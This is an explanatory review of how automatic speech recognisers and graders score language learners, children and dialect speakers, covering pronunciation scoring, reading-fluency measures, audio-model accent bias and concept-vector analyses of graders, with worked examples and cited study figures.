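In real tests, recognisers make more errors on weaker speakers, unlike in the example, where errors were unrelated to ability. The table shows the errors of Knill and colleagues' better recogniser by CEFR level. The last column gives deletions minus insertions, which is how much shorter the transcript is than what the speaker said.

| Level | Substitutions (%) | Deletions (%) | Insertions (%) | WER (%) | Net loss of words (%) |
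|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A1 | 18.2 | 19.9 | 5.5 | 43.7 | 14.4 |
| A2 | 14.6 | 12.4 | 5.2 | 32.2 | 7.2 |
| B1 | 13.7 | 8.0 | 3.5 | 25.1 | 4.5 |
| B2 | 13.1 | 8.1 | 2.6 | 23.7 | 5.5 |
| C1 and C2 | 11.4 | 7.7 | 2.1 | 21.2 | 5.6 |

Newer recognisers show the same pattern at lower error rates. *Proficiency-Aware Adaptation and Data Augmentation for Robust L2 ASR* (2025) reports that a small Whisper model had a WER of nearly 17% for speakers at A2 and under 8% for those at C1. The data had relatively few recordings of C1 speakers, so a lack of recordings from weaker speakers does not explain the difference.

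A grader can use recognition errors as evidence of ability. For example, Gao and colleagues found that the recogniser's average confidence per word had a correlation of 0.657 with examiners' marks, almost the same as the correlation for the number of words. A grader that uses confidence as a feature may therefore agree better with examiners overall. Even without this feature, a grader trained on flawed transcripts can learn that garbled phrases usually come from beginners.

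Low recogniser confidence is misleading when a fluent speaker has an accent that the recogniser handles badly. For example, two B1 candidates might give the same answer in the same words, but with an average confidence of 0.9 for one and 0.8 for the other, whose accent was rare in the recogniser's training data. If 0.8 is typical of A2 speakers in the grader's training data, the second candidate will tend to get a lower score. Retraining the grader would not help, because the link between low confidence and weak English is real for most candidates.

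Gao and colleagues did not find that their text-based grader relied too much on the speech recognizer's confidence. The grader's scores correlated with confidence at 0.653, almost the same as the examiners' marks did. But that correlation was calculated across all candidates, and a grader could match the examiners overall while treating low confidence as a sign of weak English in one L1 group where examiners would not.

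The transcript can also contain traces of a speaker's first language. In *Bias Analysis of L2 Speaking Assessment Systems Using Concept Activation Vectors*, Labroo, Qian and Knill (2026) examined a grader that used only Whisper transcripts of BULATS answers. They looked for a pattern in the grader's internal calculations that distinguished speakers of one first language from everyone else, and measured whether strengthening that pattern would change the score. On their scale, 1 means no effect, a lower number means the score would rise, and a higher number means it would fall.

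For Dutch speakers, the figure was 0.91 in the first of the two layers examined and 0.52 in the second, which is closer to the final score. For Gujarati speakers, it was 1.03 and then 1.10. In the training data, Dutch speakers' marks averaged 0.82 points above everyone else's and Gujarati speakers' averaged 0.45 points below, so the effects were in the same direction as these differences.

Labroo and colleagues warn that this does not make the grader unfair, because the features that mark an answer as Dutch may also be signs of good English. They think the traces probably come from vocabulary and grammar. Recognition errors could also contribute, since the recogniser tends to make similar mistakes on speakers who share a first language. If so, the grader may have learned to associate some of those mistakes with low marks, and a very able Gujarati speaker could lose points for them. To check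 this, researchers would need to compare speakers with the same human marks, as studies of differential item functioning do.

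## Marking pronunciation and reading aloud against a known text

When a learner reads a sentence aloud or repeats a word, the marking software already has the text and only has to score how well the learner said it. It therefore can't mistake "cooks rice" for "looks nice", but it often rejects sounds that the learner said well and accepts ones that they got wrong. Much of this software was trained on recordings of native adults, so it can also mark learners down for an accent that listeners easily understand or for a child's ordinary voice.

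### From a text to a score for each sound

The first step is forced alignment, which finds where each expected sound begins and ends in the recording. A pronouncing dictionary turns the text into a list of sounds, so "think" becomes "th", "i", "ng" and "k". The software cuts the recording into frames, typically one every hundredth of a second. An acoustic model, the part of a recogniser that relates sounds to audio, then calculates how well each frame fits each sound. Finally, the aligner divides the frames into four consecutive stretches, one for each sound in order, choosing the division with the best total fit.

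The alignment is "forced" because the aligner must assign part of the recording to every expected sound, whether or not the speaker said it. If a learner leaves off the "k" in "think", the aligner still assigns some audio to it, perhaps part of the "ng". The "ng" may then score badly too.

Even trained phoneticians disagree about where one sound ends and the next begins, as Cao, Fan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Segmentation-Free Goodness of Pronunciation*. They add that most aligners are trained on correctly pronounced speech, so a mispronunciation can cause errors in the boundaries they mark, as can a speaker's age, accent or dialect.

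Once each sound has its stretch of audio, the software calculates a goodness-of-pronunciation (GOP) score. There are many versions. One of those that Cao, Fan and colleagues (2023) used in *An Analysis of Goodness of Pronunciation for Child Speech* compares the expected sound with whichever sound fits best:

GOP = [log P(audio | expected sound) − log P(audio | best-fitting sound)] / N

Dividing by N, the number of frames, stops long sounds from scoring worse than short ones. The expected sound is one of the candidates for best fit, so the highest possible score is 0, which means no other sound fits better.

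Suppose a learner says "sink" for "think", and the first sound lasts 10 frames. The log probability of the audio is −52 for "th" and −37 for "s", so

GOP = (−52 + 37) / 10 = −1.5

The software marks a sound as wrong if its score is below a threshold, say −1. Developers set the threshold using recordings that people have marked, often with a separate value for each sound. Moving the threshold closer to 0 catches more errors but also rejects more correct sounds.

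The next table adds two speakers whom any listener would understand. All the figures are invented.

| Speaker | Expected sound | Best-fitting sound | Log P, expected | Log P, best | Frames | GOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learner who says "sink" for "think" | th | s | −52 | −37 | 10 | −1.5 |
| Hindi speaker who says "table" without a puff of air after the "t" | t | d | −31 | −24 | 5 | −1.4 |
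| Six-year-old who says "cup" correctly | vowel of "cup" | vowel of "cap" | −46 | −34 | 8 | −1.5 |

All three fall below the threshold, though only the first speaker has said a different word. "Dable" isn't a word, so nobody would misunderstand the second. The third has a short vocal tract, which raises the resonances of every vowel. An acoustic model trained on enough Indian English and enough children's speech would fit the expected sounds in the last two rows much better.

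### Children's voices and a fixed threshold

Cao and colleagues' 2023 study shows how much a child's voice matters. They trained acoustic models on 100 hours of adults reading audiobooks and then scored other recordings. For adult audiobook readers, the GOP scores had a standard deviation of 2.4. For volunteers with many different English accents, it was 2.6. For American children aged 6 to 11, on sentences without marked errors, it was 3.6. Speakers in TED talks, many of them non-native, had the widest spread of the four groups, at 3.8. (The paper's text puts the children ahead of the TED speakers, but its chart gives these figures.)

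With a wider spread, more correct sounds fall below any given threshold. If the scores of the adult audiobook readers and the children followed bell curves with the same average, a threshold that rejects 5% of the adults' sounds would reject about 13% of the children's. This is only a rough estimate, because real GOP scores can't go above 0 and are therefore lopsided.

Cao and colleagues also simulated errors by changing which sound the software expected. With every version of the score, these errors were harder to detect in children's speech than in adults'. The children's real mispronunciations were even harder to detect, probably because a real error is often close to the right sound.

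### Learners of English

Much of the research on L2 learners uses speechocean762, a collection of recordings described by Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2021). Its 250 speakers, half of them children, have Mandarin as their first language, and each read 20 English sentences into a phone. Five experts scored every sound 2 if it was correct, 1 if it had a heavy accent, and 0 if it was wrong or missing.

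A grader fitted to these marks learns to deduct a point for a heavy accent even when the word is clear. The experts also judged whole words separately, because counting wrong sounds can mislead. Saying "akuv" for "above" and getting the second vowel slightly wrong each count as one error, but "akuv" is much harder to understand.

Scoring software sometimes expects only one of a word's accepted pronunciations. Most Chinese pupils learn to say "fast" with the long British vowel, and software that expects this vowel would mark down a learner who uses the American one. For this collection, the experts voted on which possible version of each word was closest to what the speaker had said. A live test can't have experts vote on every answer, but its developers can list both versions in the dictionary and let the aligner choose between them. This only helps with variants the developers thought of.

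With an acoustic model trained on native speech, the plain GOP score correlated at only 0.25 with the experts' marks. A grader that learned from those marks how to combine a fuller set of GOP features reached 0.45. Cao and colleagues' 2025 system raised this to 0.648. It did almost as well on children up to age 11 (0.635) as on older speakers (0.651). Half the speakers in the collection are children, so the grader may have learned to allow for their voices. The similar correlations don't rule out lower marks for children, because taking half a point off every child would leave the correlation for children unchanged.

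Correlations are also a poor guide to the accuracy of feedback on individual sounds. In *Enhancing GOP in CTC-Based Mispronunciation Detection with Phonological Knowledge*, Parikh, Tejedor-Garcia and colleagues (2025) tested a GOP score with forced alignment on individual sounds in speechocean762. The score caught 60.5% of the 3,401 mispronounced sounds, or about 2,060. But only 26.2% of the sounds it flagged were mispronounced, so it also raised about 5,800 false alarms.

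The software's overall accuracy was 92.4%. Accepting every sound would have been more accurate, because 96.3% of the 91,044 sounds were correct. A learner who trusted the feedback would spend most of their practice on sounds they already pronounced correctly.

Parikh and colleagues also tested the method on 71 pupils learning English at Dutch secondary schools, and only 16.5% of the flagged sounds were errors. This figure is less reliable because nobody had marked the pupils' pronunciation. Instead, the researchers created artificial errors by changing the expected sounds, so any real mispronunciation of another sound that the software flagged counted as a false alarm.

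### Doing without boundaries

Some newer methods avoid forced alignment altogether. Cao and colleagues' 2025 method compares two probabilities for the whole recording:

GOP = log P(expected sounds | recording) − log P(expected sounds with anything in this position | recording)

In the version that worked best on real errors, "anything" means any single sound or none. The software adds up the probabilities for every possible set of boundaries instead of choosing one, and it no longer has to assign part of a neighbouring sound to one the speaker left out.

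Cao and colleagues tested this on CMU Kids, a collection of recordings of American children reading sentences aloud. They measured roughly how often a mispronounced sound scores lower than a correct one, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With the same acoustic model, the result rose from 0.824 with ordinary forced alignment to 0.914 without it.

Parikh and colleagues' best method of this kind raised the share of flagged sounds that were errors from 16.5% to 50.0% on the Dutch pupils' recordings, but it caught fewer of the errors (83.1%, down from 92.9%). On speechocean762, where the errors were real, the improvement was much smaller, and only about 32% of the flagged sounds were mispronounced.

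Developers can also limit the competing sounds to those that learners are known to confuse, such as "d" for the "th" in "this". This makes scoring much faster, cutting the number of comparisons for the ten sounds in "would you like wine" from 390 to about 40. On the Dutch pupils' speech, the share of flags that were correct barely rose (from 50.0% to 50.9%), while the share of errors caught fell from 83.1% to 58.1%. On speechocean762, both figures fell. A list of common confusions also favours learners whose typical errors are on it, since the software may miss errors typical of other first languages.

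### The NOCASA challenge

Non-native children are the hardest case, and few collections of their speech come with human marks. Getman, Grósz and colleagues (2025), in *Non-native Children's Automatic Speech Assessment Challenge (NOCASA)*, released a marked collection for a competition. Children aged 5 to 12 heard a Norwegian word and repeated it, and experts gave each attempt one to five stars. Some of the children were native speakers, some were beginners, and some had never learned any Norwegian. Teams trained their systems on 10,334 recordings of 44 children and predicted the star ratings for 1,930 recordings of eight others.

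Some ratings were less common than others, so a system could do fairly well by rarely predicting them. The organisers therefore ranked systems by average recall, which is the share of recordings at each star rating that a system rated correctly, averaged over the five ratings. Guessing would score about 20%.

| System | Average recall (%) | Exactly right (%) | Average error (stars) |
|---|---|---|---|
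| Organisers' simple classifier | 22.1 | 32.7 | 1.05 |
| Organisers' fine-tuned recogniser | 36.4 | 54.5 | 0.55 |
| Best entry | 44.8 | 55.8 | 0.51 |

The organisers' better system never gave any recording one star, so its ratings for the weakest speakers would have been too high. The best entry was exactly right only slightly more often than that system, so most of its advantage came from the rarer ratings. The entry's average error of half a star is tolerable in a game, the use the organisers had in mind, but a school could hardly base a decision on its rating of one word.

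*Comparison of End-to-end Speech Assessment Models for the NOCASA 2025 Challenge* (Žavoronkov and Alumäe, 2025) describes the best entry, which used GOP features without forced alignment. Žavoronkov and Alumäe also trained the underlying Norwegian recogniser further on the children's recordings and star ratings. When they kept the recogniser fixed, average recall on their own development recordings fell from 44.0% to 32.6%, and the average error rose from 0.53 to 0.92 stars. So without this further training, the recogniser was a poor guide to how the experts rated these children's pronunciation.

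The test set had only eight children, so the ranking could easily have come out differently. A combination of Žavoronkov and Alumäe's three models had an average recall of 50.4% on their development recordings and 42.0% on the test set. The published results also don't separate native children from learners, so readers can't tell whether the systems marked one group more harshly.

### How far the human marks can be trusted

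The newest comparison, *PEDBench* (Shi, Rackauckas and colleagues, 2026), suggests that people would not agree on many of these sounds either. It tested 13 current models on the L2-ARCTIC sentences and also compared the original marks on 100 of the recordings with new ones from trained annotators. The F1 score in the table combines the share of flagged sounds that were errors with the share of errors caught. To get credit, a system also had to identify the sound the speaker made instead.

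| Marked by | Correct sounds rejected (%) | Errors accepted (%) | F1 (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Omni, fine-tuned on American English | 19.4 | 35.7 | 34.3 |
| Microsoft's Azure Pronunciation Assessment | 11.0 | 55.4 | 28.6 |
| Google's Gemini-3.8-Flash | 5.3 | 72.5 | 25.3 |
| Human annotators, second time | 8.4 | 49.2 | 42.3 |

The three systems make different trade-offs. The fine-tuned Qwen model rejects almost one in five correct sounds. Gemini rejects only one in nineteen but misses nearly three-quarters of the errors, so it would wrongly mark down learners with an accent less often but be less useful to those who want to improve.

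The human annotators accepted about half of the sounds that the original annotators had marked as errors. Shi and colleagues found that vowels and consonants such as "s" and "t" were particularly ambiguous. Some of the software's apparent mistakes are therefore matters of opinion. But the models were also unreliable when trained speakers made planned errors and a colleague checked every recording, so doubtful human marks can't fully explain the models' mistakes.

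### Words correct per minute

In a reading test, the question is usually whether the child read each word, and small differences in pronunciation shouldn't count. Many schools summarise the result as words correct per minute:

words correct per minute = 60 × (words attempted − words misread or skipped) / seconds

Suppose a pupil attempts 80 words in a minute and misreads 12, so the correct score is 68. The software rejects 6 of the words that the pupil read correctly and accepts 6 that they misread, so it also counts 68. But if the teacher asks which words the pupil found difficult, the software lists 12, including 6 that the pupil read correctly.

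The two kinds of error rarely balance so evenly, because the design of the software favours one or the other. A child might read "The horse ran into the dark barn" as "The house ran into the dark barn". Software that checks whether the sound is close enough to the printed text accepts "house", because it shares most of its sounds with "horse". Software that transcribes the speech first and then compares the transcript with the text may catch "house", but it also has to choose among all the words in the language for the rest of the sentence. With a child's voice, it might output "The house ran in to the duck barn".

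| Scored by | Words accepted (out of 7) | Words correct per minute |
|---|---|---|
| Careful listener | 6 | 72 |
| Software that expects the printed text | 7 | 84 |
| Open transcription | 4 | 48 |

Open transcription can also miss a child's reading error. If the printed word is the obvious one in context, the software may write it even though the child said something else.

For a whole passage, the software's count depends on how many words the child gets right (C) and wrong (M), the share of correct words that the software rejects (r), and the share of misread words that it accepts (a):

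software's count = (1 − r) × C + a × M

Software that expects the text might reject 1% of correct words and accept half of the misread ones. Open transcription might accept only 10% of misread words but reject 5% of a fluent reader's correct words and 20% of a struggling reader's, because hesitant reading is harder to recognise. With these invented rates, the scores for one minute of reading are:

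| Reader | Attempted | Misread | True score | Software that expects the text | Open transcription |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fluent | 120 | 2 | 118 | 118 | 112 |
| Struggling | 40 | 12 | 28 | 34 | 24 |

For the fluent reader, both scores are within about 5% of the truth. For the struggling reader, the first score is about a fifth too high, because the more mistakes a child makes, the more the software can miss. If the school offers extra help to pupils who score below 30, this child won't get it. Open transcription would correctly identify the child as needing help, but it would also mark five or six correctly read words as wrong, which is discouraging for a child who already finds reading hard. It could also lead the school to give a slightly better reader help they don't need.

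When a child reads in a second language, an accent can sound like a misreading. A Spanish-speaking pupil who sees "sheep" and says something close to "ship" may have read the word correctly. Open transcription would probably output "ship", and the test would count an error. Software that expects "sheep" would be more likely to accept the pronunciation, but it would be just as likely to accept it from a child who had misread the word.

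### Why a good correlation for passages proves little about words

Developers often cite the correlation between a reading test's scores and a human scorer's as evidence that the test works. That correlation can be very high even if the software misses every mistake. In the following invented example, five pupils each read for one minute.

| Pupil | Words attempted | Words misread | Words correct per minute |
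|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 12 | 28 |
| B | 70 | 8 | 62 |
| C | 95 | 5 | 90 |
| D | 120 | 4 | 116 |
| E | 145 | 2 | 143 |

Software that accepted every word would give the pupils the scores in the second column, which have a correlation above 0.99 with those in the last. Pupils differ far more in reading speed than in how many words they misread, so counting how far each one got is nearly enough to rank them. The software would still overstate A's score by 43%, and its feedback on individual words would be useless.

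To know whether a reading test can judge single words, a school would need to see how many misread words the test catches and how many correct words it rejects, preferably for weak and strong readers separately. Overall accuracy doesn't show this, for the same reason as with speechocean762.

Results on the CMU Kids recordings give some idea of how difficult these judgements are, although the recordings are marked for individual sounds, not words. The best model that Shi and colleagues tried on them had an F1 score of 54.6. Their annotators scored 66.2 when they marked 100 of the recordings again. Both the model and the annotators did better than on the adult learners in L2-ARCTIC, but even the annotators accepted about a fifth of the sounds originally marked as errors.

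Fluency scores avoid some of this difficulty because they depend heavily on timing. In *Automated evaluation of children's speech fluency for low-resource languages*, Zhang, Abdul Latiff and colleagues (2025) scored children's Tamil and Malay by giving a GPT model their recognition errors, speaking speed and ratio of speech to pauses, along with a few examples that people had scored. This was significantly more accurate than asking ChatGPT-4o to judge the recordings directly.

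### Retelling a story in Atlanta

Retelling a story falls between reading aloud and free speech, because speakers choose their own words but the scorer knows which ones to listen for. *An Equitable Framework for Automatically Assessing Children's Oral Narrative Language Abilities* (Johnson, Veeramani and colleagues, 2023) used recordings of 184 pupils in grades 3 to 8 from the Atlanta area. Each pupil heard a story, retold it, and got a point for every listed keyword used in the right order and tense. Two trained people scored each recording and settled disagreements by discussion.

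Johnson and colleagues divided the scores into five equal bands and tried to predict each pupil's band from an automatic transcript. Their first method searched the transcript for the keywords. It put 86.4% of pupils in the right band with Whisper's transcripts and 88.0% with human transcripts. Whisper's word error rate was 26.8%, but it recognized 93.7% of the keywords, and the search used little else.

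The search's accuracy depended heavily on the recogniser, and WER was a poor predictor of which one would work best. With wav2vec 2.0, the WER was 37.0% and the search was right for 61.4% of pupils. With a large version of HuBERT, another recogniser, the WER was higher (43.9%), but the search was right for 73.3%.

The second method was a grader that combined the language model BERT with measures of vocabulary and story structure. It was trained on some of the pupils' scores and on articles written for different ages. It could use the order of events and who did what, which a keyword search can't. With Whisper's transcripts it was right 98.5% of the time, but each test covered only about 74 pupils, so one wrong grade lowered a test's accuracy by more than a percentage point.

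The pupils spoke English as their first language, and 116 of them spoke African American English, a dialect with its own grammar and pronunciation. The table shows the percentage of each group that each method put in the right band.

| Group | Pupils | Whisper's WER (%) | Keyword search, human transcripts | Keyword search, Whisper | Trained grader, human transcripts | Trained grader, Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
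| African American English | 116 | 26.8 | 87.9 | 84.4 | 94.0 | 94.1 |
| Other dialects | 68 | 25.4 | 88.2 | 89.7 | 99.2 | 99.2 |
| Poor readers | 142 | 27.0 | 88.0 | 85.9 | 95.0 | 89.5 |
| Good readers | 32 | 21.1 | 87.5 | 87.5 | 97.5 | 96.9 |
| Reading disorder and language impairment | 27 | 34.5 | 88.8 | 85.0 | 87.8 | 85.0 |

With the keyword search, the dialect gap appears only on Whisper's transcripts, where the two groups differ by 5.3 points, compared with 0.3 on human transcripts. Whisper missing more of the keywords in African American English could explain this. But the change amounts to four more pupils in the wrong band in one group and one fewer in the other, so it could be due to chance.

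The trained grader has a gap of about 5 points with either kind of transcript, so recognition errors can't explain it. Johnson and colleagues call the grader relatively unbiased across dialects, although it put 5.9% of speakers of African American English in the wrong band, compared with 0.8% of other speakers. One possible cause is that much of its training text was written in standard English.

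Recognition errors seem to matter more for reading level. When Whisper's transcripts replaced human ones, the trained grader's accuracy fell by 5.5 points for poor readers and by 0.6 for good readers. A school would probably use such a test to find poor readers.

These group figures are unreliable, however. The two dialect results average 96.0% when weighted by the number of pupils, not 98.5%. The 32 good readers also seem to be the same children as a control group without impairment, since the two groups have identical WER and keyword results. Yet the trained grader's accuracy with Whisper's transcripts is 96.9% for the good readers and 99.9% for the control group. If accuracy for the same children can differ by 3 points between calculations, a 5-point gap between dialects is weak evidence in either direction.

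A single overall figure would have hidden all of this. *Addressing Bias in Automated Child Language Assessment*, from the same UCLA laboratory, proposes that evaluations explicitly measure the gaps between groups instead of reporting only overall accuracy.

Accuracy by group doesn't show whether the children placed in the wrong band were scored too high or too low. The scoring rules could also disadvantage some children before any software is involved. Speakers of African American English sometimes use the plain form of a verb for the past, so a child who says "he walk home" may lose the point for "walked". An automated grader trained on those scores would also deduct the point, even if the transcript were accurate.

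## Graders that score the sound directly

Some newer graders take the recording as input, so a word the recogniser gets wrong doesn't necessarily lower the learner's mark. But the recording also gives them information about the learner's accent, age and sex, most of which a transcript leaves out. In a 2026 experiment, general-purpose models rated the same words lower when they were spoken in some accents. An analysis of a grader trained on examiners' marks found little sign that it used information about speakers' first language, but the evidence is weaker than it first appears.

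### Two ways to mark from sound

Developers can take a model that already processes speech and train it on recordings that examiners have marked. They can instead ask an audio language model, a general-purpose language model that accepts sound, to rate a recording.

Lin and colleagues trained a grader based on Microsoft's Phi-4 that takes in a learner's whole Speak & Improve test at once, with the instructions as text and the answers as sound. The model processes both together, and a final layer produces a score for each of four tasks and one for the whole test. Taking in the whole test at once reduced the typical error to 0.362 points, from 0.412 for an earlier version that marked each answer separately and averaged the results.

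Also giving the grader a summary of how Whisper represents the sound before turning it into words lowered the error only to 0.360. Graders that used only such summaries had a typical error of 0.383, so most of the information needed for grading seems to be available without a transcript. The words may still matter, because Whisper's representation of the sound already contains many clues to them.

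Ma, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using Speech Large Language Models*, compared training a model to predict the mark as a number with training it to choose a level. A model that chooses levels can still give marks in between. If it assigns a 70% probability to B1 (3 points) and 30% to B1+ (3.5 points), the mark is the weighted average, 3.15. Their models outperformed the earlier graders on two sets of recordings and did well on tasks they had not been trained to mark.

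Asking a language model for a rating requires no marked recordings. *Natural Language-based Assessment of L2 Oral Proficiency using LLMs* (2025) tried this with text, giving a language model a learner's transcript and the descriptions of each level that human examiners use. The results were competitive with those of trained graders. A company could give an audio language model the same descriptions and the recording. This takes little work to set up, but nothing ensures that the model's B1 ratings match the marks that examiners give.

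A grader that works from the recording can detect an "um" that a recogniser would have left out, or a wrong tense that the recogniser would have corrected. It can still get words wrong. When Roll and Graham used Phi-4 as a recogniser, it made more errors on non-native readers than on native ones. It may get the same words wrong when it grades, and an examiner would have no transcript in which to spot the mistake.

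Scoring the sound directly can also introduce bias. A grader that uses only the text must give the same mark to two answers with the same transcript, but one that uses the audio can mark them differently. Marks for pronunciation should reflect differences in the sound, but there is no good reason for marks for content to do so. He, Qi and colleagues, in *The Model Hears You*, point out that audio models keep intonation that transcription would lose, but also cues to the speaker's identity, which the model or its users could misuse. They recommend considering the principle of least privilege, a rule from computer security that each part of a system should get only the information it needs. In a language test, this would mean marking content from the transcript alone, but then the recogniser's errors would matter again.

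### The same words in different accents

*The Cost of Sounding Different*, a University of Washington study presented in October 2026, tested whether audio language models judge the same words differently in different accents. Synthetic voices read the same scripts in five accents, and four models rated the delivery and content of each recording from 1 to 7. The models transcribed the accents well but rated the Chinese and Nigerian voices lower, even on content.

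The lower content ratings are the clearest evidence of bias, because the content was identical. Transcription errors are unlikely to explain them, because the models transcribed the speech well. A company that checked only for an error-rate gap between accents could therefore have judged these models fair. The delivery ratings are harder to interpret, since the recordings differed in delivery and some may have been harder to follow. A rating from 1 to 7 also has no fixed relation to a CEFR level, so the results do not show how many candidates would be placed in a different band.

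Using synthetic voices keeps the wording the same, but the voices may differ in more than accent. If the software was trained on fewer Nigerian speakers than American ones, for instance, its Nigerian voice might have an odd rhythm that no Nigerian has, and the models might be marking down the rhythm. An experiment could also understate the bias if the synthetic accents are milder than those of real people. *How Should We Evaluate Naturalness for Synthetic Speech with a Foreign Accent?* (2026) examined UTMOS, software that predicts how natural listeners will find a voice. On recordings of Japanese people speaking English, it tended to give lower scores to less proficient speakers, although all of them were human. Developers who use such software to choose between synthetic voices may therefore end up with accents that are too mild.

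The Washington researchers also ran a check with 52 human speakers, or about ten per accent if they divided the speakers evenly among the five accents. Comparing two groups of ten can reliably detect only a difference larger than the usual spread between speakers within a group, so such a check could catch a large bias but would often miss a modest one.

Other experiments suggest that effects found with synthetic voices are not just products of the software. *Bias in the Ear of the Listener* (2026) had models answer 400 spoken general-knowledge questions, first in standard synthetic voices and then in voices cloned from an American, a British and an Indian speaker. The pattern of bias was much the same with both kinds of voice. Speeding up or slowing down the cloned voices by a quarter affected the answers more than changing their loudness did. This could matter for slow speakers, although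 the models were answering questions rather than rating the speaker.

*VIBE* (2026) used recordings of real people and found that the size of the accent effect depended heavily on the task. Its index of how much a model's responses shift with the speaker's accent averaged 8.25 when the models gave advice and 1.97 when they reviewed a candidate. Reviewing a candidate is closer to marking a test, so the advice results probably exaggerate the risk to test-takers. These figures come from the 24 speakers in L2-ARCTIC. A second collection of recordings gave a similar ranking of the models from most to least biased (correlation 0.76).

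The measured effect of accent also depends on the scoring method. *The Voice Behind the Words* (2026) compared three models' replies to speakers with different accents, using another language model to judge how helpful the replies were. When the judge scored each reply from 1 to 5, accent had no significant overall effect, partly because so many replies got a 3, although one model, LFM2-Audio, had a gap of 0.59 points between southern British and Eastern European speakers. The difference was clearer when the judge had to choose between replies to two accents. Replies to Eastern European speakers won only 31.6% of these comparisons and lost to every other accent. A testing company that looks only at average ratings on a coarse scale could miss a bias like this.

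In *Real-Time Voice AI Hears but Does Not Listen*, Bartelds, Bianchi and Zou (2026) tested four voice systems newer than those in the Washington study, including OpenAI's GPT Realtime 2 and Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash Live, on tasks where both the words and the delivery carried meaning. The systems acted on the words more than on the delivery. That might make them less prone to accent bias, but it would also make them poor judges of fluency or intonation. The tasks did not involve marking, so neither effect can be safely assumed without testing the systems as markers.

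### What a trained grader encodes and what it uses

Labroo and colleagues examined the internal workings of two trained graders. One was the text grader described earlier, which receives only Whisper's transcripts. The other, also based on Whisper, receives both the transcript and the sound, so recognition errors can still affect its marks. Adding the sound improved grading only slightly. On the BULATS recordings, the text grader's marks had a correlation of 0.756 with human marks, and the audio grader's had 0.786.

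Their method uses concept activation vectors (CAVs). Each layer of a grader describes a speaker with a list of numbers, which can be thought of as a point in space. If the points for Dutch speakers lie mostly on one side, a simple classifier can draw a boundary between them and everyone else. The CAV is an arrow that points straight across the boundary to the Dutch side. A second arrow shows the direction in which the score rises fastest. Labroo and colleagues compare the two:

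sensitivity = 1 − cosine of the angle between the arrows

As before, a value of 1 means no effect, because the arrows are then at right angles. A lower value means that moving a speaker towards the Dutch side raises the score.

Suppose a layer has only two numbers, one for fluency and one for accent, and the score is 2 + 0.5 × fluency. If speakers of some language differ from everyone else only in accent, their CAV points along the accent axis, at right angles to the direction in which the score increases, and the sensitivity is 1. A classifier can detect the speakers' first language from this layer, so the grader encodes it, but it does not affect the score.

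Now suppose these speakers are also more fluent than average, so the CAV points 0.6 along the fluency axis and 0.8 along the accent axis. The cosine is 0.6 and the sensitivity drops to 0.4. The grader seems to favour the group, but it is only rewarding fluency, and accent still has no effect on the score.

The audio grader encodes far more about the speaker than the text grader does. Using the first of the two layers Labroo and colleagues examined in the audio grader, a classifier identified Thai speakers with 81.5% accuracy and Dutch speakers with 88.5%, where chance is 50%. For the text grader, the figures were 50.0% and 66.2%. The audio figures may be somewhat inflated, because the classifier was tested on the same 1,657 speakers it was trained on and had 2,048 numbers describing each one, enough to separate almost any two groups. Labroo and colleagues added a penalty to limit this, which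 seems to have had some effect, since accuracy for Italian speakers was only 64.9%.

### Does the audio grader ignore first language?

Labroo and colleagues conclude that the audio grader's sensitivities to first language, age and gender stay close to 1, the value for no effect. The table gives cosines, calculated as 1 minus the published sensitivity, because they are easier to compare when 0 means no effect. A positive cosine means that moving towards the group raises the score. The last row gives the typical size of the cosine for a random direction, which is about 1/√d in a layer with d numbers.

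| Group | Text grader, first layer | Text grader, second layer | Audio grader, first layer | Audio grader, second layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A2 or above | 0.19 | 0.54 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| B1 or above | 0.17 | 0.37 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| B2 or above | 0.11 | 0.24 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| Dutch speakers | 0.09 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.11 |
| Gujarati speakers | −0.03 | −0.10 | 0.00 | −0.04 |
| Women | 0.01 | −0.11 | −0.02 | −0.04 |
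| Random direction (typical size) | 0.04 | 0.22 | 0.02 | 0.13 |

In the audio grader's second layer, the one closer to the score, the cosine is 0.11 both for Dutch speakers and for speakers at A2 or above. Both correspond to a published sensitivity of 0.89. A grader that ignored whether a speaker had got beyond beginner level could hardly agree so well with human examiners. A sensitivity this close to 1 therefore does not prove that a characteristic, such as being Dutch, has no influence.

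This layer has 64 numbers, so a random direction would typically have a cosine of about 0.13, positive or negative. Every figure in the column is smaller in size than that. Labroo and colleagues repeated the analysis five times and got almost identical results, but this shows only that the classifier finds the same direction each time. The method does not seem sensitive enough in this layer to detect whether the grader uses first language.

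The first layer supports their conclusion better. The cosine there is 0.00 for Gujarati speakers and 0.04 for Dutch speakers, about a quarter of the figure for A2 or above. But the Dutch figure is still more than half the figure for B2 or above, and whether a speaker is at B2 or above should certainly affect the score.

The cosine also doesn't measure how many points one group gains over another. That depends on the angle, how steeply the score rises, and how far apart the groups are. Two graders with the same cosine could therefore give Dutch speakers very different advantages.

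Labroo and colleagues tried to get cleaner arrows with a sparse autoencoder, a second model that rewrites each list of numbers as a longer list that is mostly zeros. Classifiers identified the groups more easily from the longer lists. But when the researchers converted the arrows back to the original form, the sensitivities moved towards 1, even where the grader should be sensitive. For speakers at B1 or above, the sensitivity in the audio grader's second layer went from 0.88 to 1.01, so the method no longer detected an effect that must exist. The researchers concluded that the method did not improve the measurement of bias.

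### Why the text grader seems to favour Dutch speakers

The text grader's cosine of 0.48 for Dutch speakers is the largest for any first language in the table. Labroo and colleagues link this to Dutch speakers' higher marks, which averaged 0.82 points above everyone else's. As in the second half of the fluency example, a classifier trained to detect Dutch speakers can identify many of them by detecting good English, and its arrow will then point towards higher scores.

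A rough calculation shows how far it could get. Speakers at B2 or above averaged 4.56 and the rest, who were nearly as numerous, 2.79. If the scores follow a bell curve, this implies a standard deviation of about 1.1 points. A classifier that knew nothing but each speaker's score, and put the boundary halfway between the two group averages, would have an accuracy of

Φ(0.82 / (2 × 1.1)) ≈ 65%

where Φ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below the given value. The real classifier's accuracy was 66.2% in the first layer and 65.6% in the second. The text grader's "Dutch" pattern may therefore be little more than a pattern for good English.

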